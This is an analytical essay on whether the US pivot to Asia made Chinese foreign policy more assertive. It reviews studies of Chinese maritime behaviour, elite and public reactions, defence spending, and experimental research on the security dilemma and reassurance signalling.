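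Johnston makes one exception, for maritime disputes. In the South China Sea, Chinese agencies patrolled more often and took greater risks to defend Chinese fishing boats. He thinks other claimants' efforts to give their claims a legal basis may have triggered some of this. He warns against generalising from these disputes to all Chinese foreign policy, just as he thinks it would have been too simple to call the United States a wholly revisionist power because it invaded Iraq.

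Chen and Pu (2014), in *Debating China's Assertiveness*, welcomed the study but argued that its definition of assertiveness was too narrow and that it underestimated the significance of the change. According to Jerdén, they distinguish between offensive assertiveness, defensive assertiveness (a confrontational response to what others have done) and constructive assertiveness (taking a larger part in solving common problems). If China did more of all three, it would be changing course even if it made few new threats.

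The political scientist Aaron Friedberg also thinks the shift was real. He includes some signs that Johnston's definition leaves out, such as larger naval and air exercises, displays of new weapons and a triumphalist tone in official statements. Friedberg summarises Johnston as saying that China's behaviour was not especially new or assertive, and that its forceful acts were mostly responses to provocation. This summary is too harsh because it omits Johnston's exception for maritime disputes.

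Johnston's original article already gives his reason for resisting a looser definition. If "assertive" can mean arrogant, tough or merely more active, nobody can measure whether China was more assertive in 2010 than in 1999. This seems right as a point about method, but a definition limited to explicit threats will miss a government that stops asking permission and acts, which is much of what China was doing at sea.

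Jerdén thinks Johnston did not go far enough. He adds four episodes, including China's reaction to the Nobel Peace Prize for the dissident Liu Xiaobo, and concludes that China did not make a general turn toward assertiveness in 2009–2010. If he is right, American officials who believed in that turn may have been responding to something that had not happened. Johnston warned that talk of a newly assertive China could contribute to a security dilemma. Jerdén notes that other governments might harden their policies and so provoke the assertiveness they expected, which is close to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. This cannot explain much of the American build-up, however, because the build-up began years before anyone was discussing a newly assertive China.

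### Counting what China did at sea

Even the doubters find some change at sea, so its date matters. In *Measuring state behavior in maritime and territorial disputes*, Andrew Chubb recorded China's conduct in the South China Sea from 1970 to 2015. He counts as assertive any statement or act that strengthens a state's position in a dispute, and sorts them into four categories. Declarative acts are verbal or legal claims, such as a new domestic law. Demonstrative acts, such as patrols, surveys and construction, exercise control without confronting anyone. Coercive acts threaten or impose punishment, for instance by ramming another country's ship. The fourth category is the use of force, which includes seizing a reef. Chubb puts an act that fits several categories in the most serious one.

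Chubb then compared each calendar year with the one before, counting a case whenever China did something new, or did something more often or over a wider area. He found 132 cases. News reports would have skewed the count toward recent years. For example, the foreign press hardly noticed when China attacked Vietnamese forces and seized six reefs in 1988. Chubb therefore relied heavily on Chinese material written for officials, including internal chronologies and the yearbooks of maritime agencies.

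China advanced its position in some way in all but four of the 46 years, and especially quickly in 1973–75, 1987–89, 1992–95 and from 2007 onward. In the first three surges, it was largely taking advantage of times when outside powers seemed less likely to stop it, rather than responding to American pressure. China took the rest of the Paracel Islands from South Vietnam as the United States was withdrawing from the region, moved into the Spratly Islands as Soviet support for Vietnam weakened, and occupied Mischief Reef after the Soviet collapse and American military cuts in East Asia.

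The surge that began in 2007 lasted much longer and relied more on coercion. Chubb found 13 new or intensified coercive acts in the 37 years to 2006 and 19 in the next nine, about six times the earlier yearly rate. Without the coercive acts, the difference between the two periods is no longer statistically significant, so the change was mainly in method.

China made the decisions behind it even earlier. It ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996 and wrote wide maritime claims into domestic law in 1998. In January 1999 it set up an agency, China Marine Surveillance, to patrol the waters it claimed. In October 2000 the State Council, China's cabinet, allotted 1.6 billion yuan for 13 large patrol ships. The first arrived in late 2004 and six more in 2005. Regular patrols began in the East China Sea in 2006 and reached the South China Sea in early 2007.

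This is the best evidence against the claim that American policy after 2010 turned China hostile. The money for the ships came eleven years before the pivot and about four years before the build-up that Silove describes. The timing also weakens Doshi's explanation, since the full scale of the financial crisis became clear only in the second half of 2008. Chubb concludes that the crisis at most entrenched a policy already under way. He also rejects nationalist pressure as the cause, because Chinese internet searches about the South China Sea rose only from 2009, and the authorities kept a mid-2007 operation against Vietnamese ships secret for more than six years. Other claimants' behaviour may have contributed. Vietnam had been developing energy projects with foreign companies inside China's claimed area since 2004, and an internal Chinese report recommended more patrols to maintain the dispute.

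The dataset does not rule out a later effect of the pivot. Chubb counted a record nine cases in 2012, the year China seized Scarborough Shoal, but he argues that this was a spike rather than a turning point. The average fell back to 5.3 cases a year in 2013–2015, close to the 5.1 average for 2007–2015. But those averages imply only about four cases a year from 2007 to 2011, compared with about six from 2012 to 2015. The numbers are small, and much of the difference comes from 2012 alone. The pivot may have aggravated an existing advance, but the figures are equally compatible with China acting more often because it had a larger fleet.

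Most of the acts in the dataset were also aimed at Vietnam, the Philippines and other neighbours. China could in principle have pressed its claims against them while staying on tolerable terms with the United States, as it did in the 1970s and 1980s. But one old Chinese position did concern the United States directly. During the 1974 law of the sea negotiations, China claimed authority over foreign military activities within 200 nautical miles of its coast. The United States doesn't accept that claim, and it operates surveillance ships such as the *Impeccable* in those waters. The two governments understood each other well enough on this point, but they wanted incompatible things.

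### Arming against the United States in the 1990s

China was also preparing to fight American forces long before the pivot. According to Doshi's Brookings article, it had spent about two decades on weapons meant to complicate an American intervention before Hu put more emphasis on projecting power abroad. The preparations go back at least to the Gulf War, when Chinese officers watched American precision weapons destroy an army equipped much like their own, and they became more urgent after two later crises.

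In June 1995 the United States let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit his old university, Cornell. Beijing saw the visit as a step toward recognising Taiwan as a separate state. The PLA fired missiles into the sea near the island that summer and again in March 1996, just before Taiwan's first direct presidential election. Johnston reads the exercises partly as a message to Washington that the Chinese civil war was not over. President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups. China had little that could threaten them, and it soon ordered two Russian destroyers armed with supersonic missiles designed to sink large ships.

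The second crisis came in May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said it had used outdated maps, an explanation that many Chinese still reject. Chinese authorities let students pelt the American embassy in Beijing with rocks and bottles. Johnston found that 165 of the 447 reports on the bombing in the *People's Daily* that year described American or NATO behaviour as "barbaric". China's leaders also sped up work on weapons that could offset American superiority.

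These programmes were producing results before the pivot. In December 2010 Admiral Robert Willard, the American commander in the Pacific, said that a Chinese ballistic missile designed to hit aircraft carriers had reached an early operational stage. Two weeks later China flew its first stealth fighter while the US defence secretary was visiting Beijing. Weapons like these take many years to develop, so China began work on them well before 2011.

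The pivot cannot have caused the missile programme, but the programme was partly a response to earlier US actions. Those who blame Washington can therefore move the starting date back to 1996, while those who blame Beijing can reply that the United States sent the carriers only after China had fired missiles near Taiwan. Beijing will point in turn to Lee's visa. The Pentagon later responded to the missile programme with AirSea Battle, so the sequence looks like a spiral. Yet the two governments also disagreed about Taiwan itself, and China had reason to want such weapons even if it believed that the United States would never attack first.

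Moving the date back also changes which American actions the critics are faulting. Between 1995 and 1999, the United States granted a visa, deployed forces in a crisis and carried out a bombing that Washington called a mistake, while engagement was still official policy. In November 1999, six months after the bombing, the two governments signed the trade agreement that cleared the way for China to join the World Trade Organization. China joined two years later and continued its work on the missiles.

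## How did Beijing read American policy, and did it respond to it?

China's patrols and missile programmes began too early to be a response to the pivot, but the pivot may still have made Chinese policy harsher. Robert Ross, a political scientist at Boston College, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Problem With the Pivot* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2012). He accepts that China alienated its neighbours in 2009 and 2010, but argues that Washington misunderstood why and that its response led to more of the same behaviour.

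### Ross's argument

Ross begins with most of the disputes that Johnston later examined. He thinks Chinese leaders were frightened, though many American analysts took the disputes as signs of confidence. The leaders knew their armed forces were far weaker than America's, and they had been through two bad years at home. A four-trillion-yuan stimulus in late 2008 fed inflation, and urban unemployment in 2009 was the highest since 1980. The official count of "mass incidents", or illegal protests of five or more people, rose from 120,000 in 2008 to over 180,000 in 2010. Many ordinary Chinese also believed that the financial crisis had made their country a great power, and they wanted it to act like one. Ross argues that the leaders were no longer sure growth would keep them popular, so they tried to satisfy nationalists with tough diplomacy.

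Ross's argument requires China's leaders and public to have drawn opposite lessons from the same crisis, and he infers the leaders' fear from their circumstances, not from documents. The texts Doshi cites suggest that Hu, like the public, thought American power was slipping. Nationalist pressure may explain the threats over Taiwan arms sales or the quarrel with Japan in 2010. But Chubb found that it came too late to explain the patrols in the South China Sea.

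Ross accepts most of the pivot. In *US Grand Strategy, the Rise of China, and US National Security Strategy* (2013), he argues that the United States must balance China's power and can do so from the sea, with island and coastal partners such as Japan, the Philippines and Singapore. On the Asian mainland, China's army can coerce neighbouring countries, and the American navy can do little to stop it. He therefore thinks the Obama administration went wrong in three places.

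The Bush administration had cut American troops in South Korea by 40% and agreed to hand over wartime command of South Korean forces in 2012. After North Korea sank a South Korean warship, the *Cheonan*, in March 2010, Obama postponed the handover to 2015, added troops and held the largest joint exercises since the Korean War. Clinton proposed a "strategic partnership" with Vietnam, which earlier administrations had kept at a distance, and the two countries' navies trained together for the first time since the Vietnam War. In Hanoi in July 2010, Clinton declared an American interest in freedom of navigation in the South China Sea and offered to support a "collaborative" process among the claimants.

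Ross (2012) overstates Clinton's position when he writes that she endorsed the negotiating positions of Vietnam and the Philippines. She also said the United States would not take sides on the territorial claims, as Wang and Yin (2013) point out in *China's Assessments of U.S. Rebalancing to Asia*. But Beijing wanted to negotiate with each claimant separately, so American support for joint talks was a position in the dispute, and the Chinese foreign minister called her remarks in effect an attack on China. All three initiatives began in 2010. Ross can use them as evidence because he dates the pivot from that year, but they don't support the view that the trouble started in late 2011.

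The last step of the argument is that Washington lost Chinese cooperation. China increased its food aid to North Korea and withdrew its support for the six-party talks on the North's nuclear programme. Between 2006 and 2010 it had voted for five UN resolutions imposing sanctions on Iran, but in 2012 it threatened to veto sanctions on Iranian oil. It also blocked American initiatives on Syria. Closer to home, Chinese patrol ships harassed Vietnamese survey boats in 2011 and confronted the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal in 2012, and Chinese oil companies announced plans to drill in disputed waters.

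Several of these episodes have other explanations. China was a large customer for Iranian oil. In March 2011 it let the Security Council authorise force in Libya, and NATO's air campaign then helped overthrow the government there. That gave Beijing a reason to block action on Syria whatever the United States did in Asia. Ross's 2013 article also dates the growth of Chinese investment in North Korea from 2009, before the United States reinforced South Korea. The maritime cases fit his argument better, because Vietnam and the Philippines had just moved closer to Washington.

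*Smart Shift* (2013), a reply to Ross from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, credits him with taking Chinese insecurity into account but says he misreads the motives behind the pivot. That may be so, but a policy can alarm its target regardless of why it was adopted. An analyst named Clarke objected more directly in a debate with Ross, described in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Critical Assessment of US Rebalancing to Asia* (2012). Clarke said there was no vast military expansion under way, many of the new activities were limited to search and rescue, and contact between the two governments had improved significantly.

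### Ross changes his mind about Korea

In his 2013 article, Ross wrote that American pressure along China's borders could not bring about cooperation. A year later, in *The Fate of the Pivot*, Ross (2014) concluded that it had done so in Korea. American deployments and exercises near China made North Korea's behaviour more damaging to Beijing's interests, and after the North's third nuclear test in February 2013, China changed its policy. It reduced oil shipments and froze some North Korean bank accounts, and the Bank of China stopped dealing with the North's main foreign exchange bank. The nuclear test alone might have led China to do this. But if Ross is right, firmness worked in Korea, as the deterrence model predicts, even though Korea was one of the three places where he had expected it to fail.

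Ross thinks the United States backed down in the other two. It stopped speaking of a strategic partnership with Vietnam, did not criticise China's occupation of Scarborough Shoal, and invited the Chinese navy to its large Pacific exercise for the first time. He regards the Obama–Xi summit of June 2013 as the culmination of both sides' efforts to de-escalate.

If American pressure had been driving China's conduct at sea, that conduct should then have become milder. For a few months it did, at least toward Vietnam and Malaysia. But in November 2013 China declared an air defence zone over the East China Sea. In December one of its warships nearly collided with an American ship watching its aircraft carrier, and in January it announced stricter enforcement of its fishing rules in the South China Sea. Ross mentions all of this and expects more because better ships will encourage China to press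 its claims harder, an explanation that doesn't involve the pivot. A defender of his original argument could say that Beijing saw little sign of an American retreat, since Washington was also sending new patrol aircraft to Japan and negotiating for wider access to bases in the Philippines.

### Official, semi-official and independent voices

The fullest study of what China said at the time is Michael Swaine's *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot* (2012). Swaine sorted Chinese statements by how far they represented the regime's views. Authoritative sources were mainly foreign and defence ministry press conferences and remarks by a few senior diplomats. Semi-official sources were *People's Daily* articles under the byline Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of the Centre" in Chinese. Everything else, including signed articles by scholars and military officers,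 was unofficial.

After October 2011, only a handful of official and semi-official statements dealt explicitly with the pivot, compared with about a hundred unofficial ones in party, army and government media. The official statements were mild. Asked about the Marines in Darwin, a foreign ministry spokesperson noted that Washington had denied any intention to contain China and added, "We hope the U.S. does what it says." The defence ministry went a little further and complained of a "Cold War mentality". Zhong Sheng and the unofficial writers were much harsher. Many said the United States was stirring up quarrels between China and its neighbours to preserve its dominance. But hardly any writer at any level wanted China to confront Washington, and most advised patience and continued economic growth.

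Swaine thinks Beijing probably told senior officials not to comment because a change of party leadership was due that autumn, a public quarrel might have driven more of Asia toward the United States, and the pivot might come to little anyway. He also thinks the leaders probably shared many of the suspicions they would not voice. The official statements are therefore good evidence of how Beijing wanted to handle Washington in 2012 but poor evidence of what it believed. The semi-official articles show what party editors were willing to print. They were close in tone to the unofficial commentary, which suggests that the suspicion was at least acceptable to the central leadership.

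Wang and Yin, both at Peking University, divide Chinese analysts into hardliners, who saw containment, and moderates, who saw competition mixed with cooperation. They conclude that policymakers largely sided with the moderates, but that the pivot still left Chinese elites and the public feeling less secure and contributed to a security dilemma. Their evidence about policymakers is weaker than their account of the debate because it consists of public statements, which Swaine's study gives reason to discount. Some of these statements, such as Dai Bingguo's essay of December 2010, also came before the pivot's formal announcement. Wang and Yin also counted articles on the American "return to Asia", "pivot" or "rebalancing" in a database of Chinese academic journals. The total more than quadrupled before Clinton's article appeared, from 41 in 2009 to 182 in 2010, then reached about 460 in 2011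 and fell to about 220 in 2012. These counts measure attention to the subject and don't distinguish articles that welcomed the Americans from those that denounced them.

Chinese strategists disagreed about whether American policy amounted to containment, although Shambaugh's *Assessing the US "Pivot" to Asia* (2013) says that virtually all of them saw it as thinly veiled containment. Several of the scholars Wang and Yin quote preferred to call it hedging, a bet on both cooperation and rivalry, and Su (2013), a researcher at the Chinese foreign ministry's own think tank, wrote that containment was the wrong word. Analysts who rejected the word could still object to the policy. *Challenge Accepted*, a study of China's response, reports that sophisticated Chinese analysts saw an attempt to "balance" China's rise, and that China regarded this as an effort to entrench an order already unbalanced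 in America's favour. On that reading, Beijing understood American policy fairly well and disliked it.

The most credible testimony may come from people who criticised their own side. In the Tokyo Foundation's *US Pivot to the Asia-Pacific and Its Impact on Regional Security* (2012), Zhu Feng of Peking University wrote that the Chinese should stop blaming the United States and its partners and reflect on their own diplomatic blunders, which had given Washington its opening. Zhu also thought the worst effect of the American "offensive" was to deepen the security dilemma. A Chinese scholar had little to gain at home from criticising China's diplomacy, so that criticism was probably sincere, though it shows only that some well-informed people held this view. He Yafei, a former vice foreign minister who had become deputy director of the government's Overseas Chinese Affairs Office, discussed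 Beijing's view of the pivot in *The Trust Deficit* in 2013. He later called for closer work on trade and on managing conflict in East Asia in *China and the US must chip away at their trust deficit*. His candour is harder to judge, because a serving official writing for foreign readers may be delivering a message.

### What the surveys found

For *U.S.-China Security Perceptions Survey*, Swaine, Odell and colleagues (2013) asked the same questions in both countries between March and August 2012. They surveyed 1,004 American adults, 2,597 urban Chinese adults, and 305 American and 358 Chinese members of the elite. One of the Chinese project leaders was Luo Yuan, the general who had said in 2010 that it was time to "settle accounts" with the United States over Taiwan.

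Only 15% of the American public and 12% of the Chinese public called the other country an enemy, and "competitor" was the most common answer in both countries. Among government elites, 27% of the Chinese called the United States an enemy, and only 2% of the Americans said the same of China. But that 27% was about twenty people from a group of 75, who were mostly retired and mostly from provincial and city governments, whereas the Americans were serving national officials.

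When asked which country posed the greatest threat to China, between 63% (the public) and 81% (business leaders) of each Chinese group named the United States. Translation may explain part of this, because the Chinese questionnaire asked about a "threat" where the English one asked about a "danger". But it cannot explain why most Chinese groups picked the American military presence in East Asia as the most serious from a list of possible threats.

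At a workshop on the results, Chinese participants attributed the distrust partly to the pivot, which they thought Washington had not explained well enough, and to American deployments around China. They also mentioned trade disputes, hostile coverage in both countries' media, and a belief that the United States wanted to Westernise and divide China. A follow-up, the Carnegie Endowment's *Perception and Misperception in American and Chinese Views of the Other* (2015), traces Chinese mistrust of the outside world mainly to schooling and the media. It also suggests that credible reassurance might work on Chinese officials, which lends some support to Ross's argument.

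With no comparable survey from before 2010, these figures cannot show that the pivot increased distrust. They do show that majorities in every American elite group thought the world would be more stable if the United States remained the leading superpower, while majorities in every Chinese group preferred a balance of power between the two countries. One American participant said a senior Obama official had asked the Chinese why they reacted so strongly to Taiwan arms sales that were smaller than earlier ones, and they replied, "Well, we're stronger now." The story is second-hand, but it fits neither Ross's account of insecurity nor the idea that American policy had become more threatening.

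### Scarborough Shoal, the air defence zone and the new islands

The confrontation at Scarborough Shoal, a reef west of the Philippine island of Luzon, began in April 2012 when a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen and Chinese patrol ships intervened. The Philippine ships left in June, and China has controlled the shoal since. Ross sees this as a warning to small countries that relied on American support. He adds that before 2011 China had not detained Philippine ships or sent government vessels into the disputed waters around the Spratly Islands. The claim about government vessels is hard to reconcile with Chubb's finding that regular Chinese patrols reached the South China Sea in 2007.

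Ross's reading has some merit. In November 2011, aboard an American destroyer in Manila Bay, Clinton had promised to stand and fight with the Philippines. That may have encouraged Manila to send a warship and Beijing to show that the promise was empty. But Swaine found that Chinese officials blamed Manila for the crisis and did not accuse Washington of being behind it. The immediate cause was a local dispute, which China won with a patrol fleet it had been building for a decade. The pivot may have affected how hard both sides pushed.

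The air defence zone had even more to do with Japan. In September 2012 the Japanese government bought three of the islands that Japan calls the Senkaku and China the Diaoyu, to keep the nationalist governor of Tokyo from acquiring them. Washington had opposed the purchase. China responded with regular patrols inside the islands' territorial waters. The zone it announced on 23 November 2013 covered the islands and required foreign aircraft to identify themselves. Japan had run a similar zone over the same area for decades, so China could say it was catching up.

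American policy had some influence, because Clinton had confirmed in 2010 that the defence treaty with Japan covered the islands. Ross is only partly right that Washington became much more circumspect about them after 2012, since in January 2013 Clinton declared that the United States opposed any unilateral action that would undermine Japan's control. Still, the dispute over ownership explains the zone's timing and location better than the pivot does. Nationalism at home probably made it harder for Xi to do nothing, because the purchase had set off large anti-Japanese protests in Chinese cities.

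Island building is the hardest of the three to explain as a response to a particular provocation. From late 2013, Chinese dredgers piled sand onto seven reefs in the Spratlys, creating some 3,200 acres of land within about two years, with long runways on three of the new islands. China had held all seven reefs since the mid-1990s or earlier. Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Taiwan already had airstrips in the area, and in January 2013 Manila had brought a legal case against China's claims. China may have wanted to strengthen its position for these reasons, but it built far more than it needed to match its neighbours. The bases let Chinese ships and aircraft stay for long periods in waters more than 500 miles from the mainland, which any Chinese government with such claims would have found useful.

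The pivot could have given China another reason to build the islands, since they also help it watch American forces. But by Ross's own chronology, the United States was stepping back from these disputes in the months before the dredging began. It seems more likely that China was using new capacity while the risk was low, much as Chubb found it did in the 1970s and 1990s. Critics of Obama draw the same conclusion from Scarborough Shoal, where China faced little penalty for its gains.

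### Military spending

If the pivot had frightened China badly, its leaders might have devoted a larger share of the economy to the armed forces. Ross predicted in 2013 that American policy on China's periphery would raise Chinese defence spending, and an American critic in The National Interest's *The Pivot and Its Discontents* thought the announcement was helping the PLA's campaign for a larger budget. One sign of this came on 6 December 2011, three weeks after the Darwin announcement, when Hu Jintao told the navy to speed up its transformation and prepare for combat. Zhu Feng suspected that Hu was partly placating a domestic audience but might also be starting a counter-offensive.

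The budget figures show no such jump. China's official defence budget grew by 12.7% in 2011, a rate set before the pivot was announced, and by between 10% and just over 12% in each of the next four years. The budget was about 1.2% of GDP in 2011 and 1.3% in 2015. Estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which include items that the official budget leaves out, are higher, but they also stay below 2% of GDP throughout and change little.

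Economic growth accounts for most of the increase in China's military spending after 2011, and the evidence for a surge in response to the pivot is weak. But a steady share of a fast-growing economy still buys many more ships every year, and China's neighbours had to worry about those ships whatever their share of GDP. Total spending also doesn't show whether money shifted from the army to the navy.

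### Xi's charge of containment

In February 2012 Xi, then vice president, told the *Washington Post* that the Pacific had ample space for both China and the United States. On 6 March 2023 he told business delegates at a political meeting in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Chinese leaders had usually left such accusations to lower officials and newspapers. In 2012 Swaine had found such language mostly in unofficial commentary.

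The speech came five months after the October 2022 chip controls and a month after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. It also served a domestic purpose, since the delegates represented private companies in a slowing economy and Xi was blaming foreigners for part of their trouble. His view may have hardened between the two statements, or he may have held the later view all along and no longer saw a reason to hide it. By 2023 the leadership transition was long past, and Beijing had little reason to hope that American pressure would fade by itself. If his view did change, the tariffs and technology controls imposed between the two statements are a more plausible cause than the pivot, which the speech did not single out.

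The accusation has since become standard in official texts. A government white paper on national security in May 2025 accused anti-China forces in the West of trying to encircle, suppress and contain the country. Chinese scholars have differed more. Wang Jisi of Peking University, one of China's leading experts on the United States, warned in July 2010 that major confrontations would be hard to avoid. Two years later he proposed that China look westward, toward Central Asia and beyond, to escape the contest in the Pacific. In a 2024 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he and two colleagues wrote that Chinese strategists doubted American policy would change course over the next decade. But in early 2026, in *America and China at the Edge of Ruin*, published in the same magazine, Wang and the American scholar David Lampton urged both governments to take a last chance to step back. Wang evidently expects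 American hostility to last but thinks policy can still affect it.

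## Do systematic tests find a security dilemma between the two countries?

States with an ordinary conflict of interest distrust each other, as do states in a security dilemma, so the distrust that Chinese officials and scholars expressed after 2011 doesn't prove that the two countries were in a security dilemma. Political scientists have tried to tell the two situations apart by comparing military build-ups across Asia and by running experiments on Chinese and American citizens. Their results somewhat support the idea of a spiral, but give less support to the hope that better understanding would stop it.

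### Military build-ups in five countries

Liff and Ikenberry examined how the United States and four other countries had responded to China's military growth by 2014. Either uncertainty about intentions or a conflict of interest, such as rival claims to the same islands, can produce the same cycle of action and reaction, so the size of a build-up doesn't reveal its cause.

Their test combines Jervis's two variables, the balance between offence and defence and how easily observers can tell them apart, with the two sides' motives. They ask whether clashing interests drive the build-up, with at least one side wanting more than security, and, if both sides want only security, whether each understands the other's motives. Competition is likely to come from a security dilemma when both sides want only security but each misreads the other.

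| Country | Response to China by 2014 | Main cause, according to Liff and Ikenberry |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Seventh Fleet of up to 70 ships, from 50–60 a decade earlier | Security dilemma, alongside an old dispute over Taiwan |
| Australia | Plan to double its submarine fleet | Security dilemma |
| Singapore | Defence budget of $9.9 billion, from $8.4 billion in 2007; closer ties with US forces | Mild security dilemma |
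| Japan | Plan for 22 submarines, up from 16; forces moved toward its southwestern islands | Security dilemma and a conflict over islands |
| Vietnam | Official defence spending up 70% in 2011; six submarines ordered from Russia | Conflict over islands |

Australia is the clearest case of a security dilemma. It is far from China, trades heavily with it and has no territorial dispute with it. Yet in 2009 the Australian government announced what would have been its largest military build-up since the Second World War, saying that China's military growth could worry other countries if Beijing did not explain it carefully. Vietnam and China, by contrast, had little to misunderstand, because both claimed the Paracel and Spratly Islands and each knew what the other wanted.

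Liff and Ikenberry conclude that the security dilemma was a major factor for the United States. American officials complained that Beijing revealed too little about its military spending and plans, and said this forced them to prepare for the worst. Many in Beijing saw the rebalance as a purely military effort at containment, though much of it was economic and diplomatic. Liff and Ikenberry think this reaction had more to do with politics and perceptions than with the forces involved. They also argue that leaders' words can make another state feel less safe even when military power has not changed. This would apply to the announcement of the rebalance.

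Fu, Gill and colleagues (2015) responded to Liff and Ikenberry's article in "Looking for Asia's Security Dilemma" (*Correspondence in International Security*), which includes Liff and Ikenberry's reply. The dilemma is hard to find in the American case. When Liff and Ikenberry move from theory to individual countries, they rely mostly on budgets, purchases and official statements, and say little about whether offence or defence had the advantage. Whether interests clashed depends on what China wanted, which they call unknowable, so in practice they ask whether other governments thought China wanted to change things.

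Liff and Ikenberry also set aside China's territorial claims when considering whether it might be a status quo power. Those claims matter greatly to the United States because it has defence treaties with Japan and the Philippines, and so has a stake in their disputes with China. The statements Liff and Ikenberry collect don't show whether an American official who worried about China's "intentions" in 2014 was uncertain about them or understood them and objected.

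Even if they are right about the security dilemma, their account does not imply that American policy started it. They treat China's growth as the main force behind the competition and note that the American shift toward Asia began before Obama took office. They find no full-scale arms race, since defence spending in the region was rising roughly in line with economic growth. They advise Washington to avoid needlessly provocative moves and language, and Beijing to disclose more about its forces and plans. But they think it would be unwise for the United States to accept Xi's "new type of great power relations" as it stood.

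### Seeing the other side's point of view

A security dilemma depends partly on people seeing their own side's moves as defensive and failing to notice how threatening those moves look to others. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, looked for this pattern among ordinary citizens with a survey experiment in China and the United States. They found evidence of it, and it was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

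This fits the view that American deployments could alarm people in China even if Washington meant them defensively. But people who think this way will also tend to see their own government's patrols and missiles as harmless, so they will see foreign reactions to them as unprovoked. If this thinking is more common in China, the Chinese public may be slow to recognise China's part in a spiral, which complicates the case against US policy.

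Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found that taking the other country's perspective often made people favour escalation, and they conclude that scholars have overstated how much empathy helps. Imagining how things look to the other side is the usual remedy for a security dilemma, and Van Jackson offers a version of it when he advises each government to ask how far its rival is reacting to it. Don Casler and Dylan Groves write in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* that a growing number of scholars and commentators believe such efforts would promote peace, and that the idea has informed the foreign policy of the last two Democratic administrations.

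People's existing beliefs about the other country seem to explain the result. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells 2024) summarises the experiment as showing that people who saw the same action and took the other side's perspective could become more or less inclined to escalate, depending on those beliefs. Suppose China sends more ships toward Taiwan, and an American tries to see this from Beijing's side. If she thinks Chinese leaders are frightened, she will imagine them watching American carriers with alarm and may want to hold back, but if she thinks they are ambitious, she will imagine them looking for signs of weakness and may want to send another carrier.

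Landau-Wells then tested whether people who try to understand someone else's fears succeed. She divided 839 Americans into two groups. One group rated how dangerous they found either climate change or illegal immigration, and why, using nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The other group guessed how people who worried about the issue would answer. She counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of plausible answers from people who were at least moderately worried, and compared the results with 500 sets of random guesses.

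The guessers were more accurate than chance on average, but only because some of them already thought the issue was dangerous. Those who did not were right less often than random guessing would have been. Their wrong guesses were still closer to the truth than random ones, which suggests that they were trying but misunderstood the worried people. Sharing a belief about the danger mattered more than sharing a party or an ideology, and thinking about the worried people's emotions first didn't help.

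These were domestic issues, and nobody had a reason to deceive anyone, so understanding a foreign rival is presumably harder. American officials who don't consider US carriers threatening, and Chinese officials who don't consider China's missiles threatening, are in the same position as Landau-Wells's less successful guessers. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, is also cautious about recommending perspective taking as a cure for misperception.

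Considering another country's perspective may still help some people. Landau-Wells reports that Casler and Groves found it made Americans more willing to cooperate, but only those with particular partisan leanings. An official who already suspects that a rival is afraid might therefore learn something from the exercise, but for an official who is sure the rival is hostile, it may only reinforce that belief.

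Kertzer, Brutger and Quek prompted people to take another perspective as part of an experiment, so they can show that the exercise changed opinions, but not where the original distrust came from. They would have needed a matching experiment from before 2011 to tell whether American policy had made Chinese respondents more prone to this kind of thinking.

It is less clear how far the results apply to leaders. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results in which political elites and the public received the same treatment, and found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found that people deciding in groups were just as prone as individuals to several errors that favour hawkish choices, such as discounting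 an offer because it comes from an adversary. So there is some reason to expect leaders to resemble the people in these studies. But leaders also have intelligence reports, advisers and years of dealing with the other government, which no survey reproduces.

Public opinion could still limit what leaders do. An experiment run during the trade war, described in Kai Quek's entry on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, tested ways for the Chinese government to present a retreat as a win. Some of them reduced the Chinese public's disapproval of backing down. But the United States could undermine this effect by presenting its own conduct as a win, even if it was the one that had backed down. Each government may therefore have a political reason to claim victory in a way that makes compromise harder for the other.

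### Reassurance in small steps

If imagining the other side's fears is unreliable, a government could try to show its intentions through its actions. Montgomery objected that such actions are usually risky. The political scientist Andrew Kydd answered this kind of worry with a model in which two states start with small actions. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University.

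In each game, a computer paired two players and made each either "benign" or "hostile". Players knew their own type but only the odds that their partner was one or the other. They chose whether to cooperate or defect, saw what their partner had done, and then chose again. In the second round, they received the following amounts.

| What happens | A benign player gets | A hostile player gets |
|---|---|---|
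| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| The player defects and the partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| The player cooperates and the partner defects | $0 | $0 |

Two benign players are in an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so. Two hostile players are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A benign player doesn't know which kind of partner it has. If benign partners cooperate and hostile ones defect, it does better by cooperating in a single round only when the chance that its partner is benign is above one half. Models of AI races contain similar trust thresholds.

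Suppose the chance is only one in three. A first round with smaller payments can still overcome this obstacle. A hostile player who defects at once gains 33 cents multiplied by the size of the first round relative to the second, but gives up the opportunity to cheat a trusting partner later, which is worth 67 cents one time in three, or about 22 cents on average. So if the first round is worth less than two-thirds of the second, hostile players should pretend to be benign, and cooperation reveals little.

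If the first round is worth more than that, hostile players should defect, and cooperation becomes a reliable sign of a benign player. A benign player who cooperates expects to lose about 11 cents times the first round's value relative to the second, and to gain 22 cents later. It should therefore be willing to cooperate until the first round is worth twice as much as the second. Kydd showed that there is always a range of relative values in which benign players cooperate and hostile ones defect, however little the players trust each other. If states behaved like this, two peaceful governments could always escape a security dilemma.

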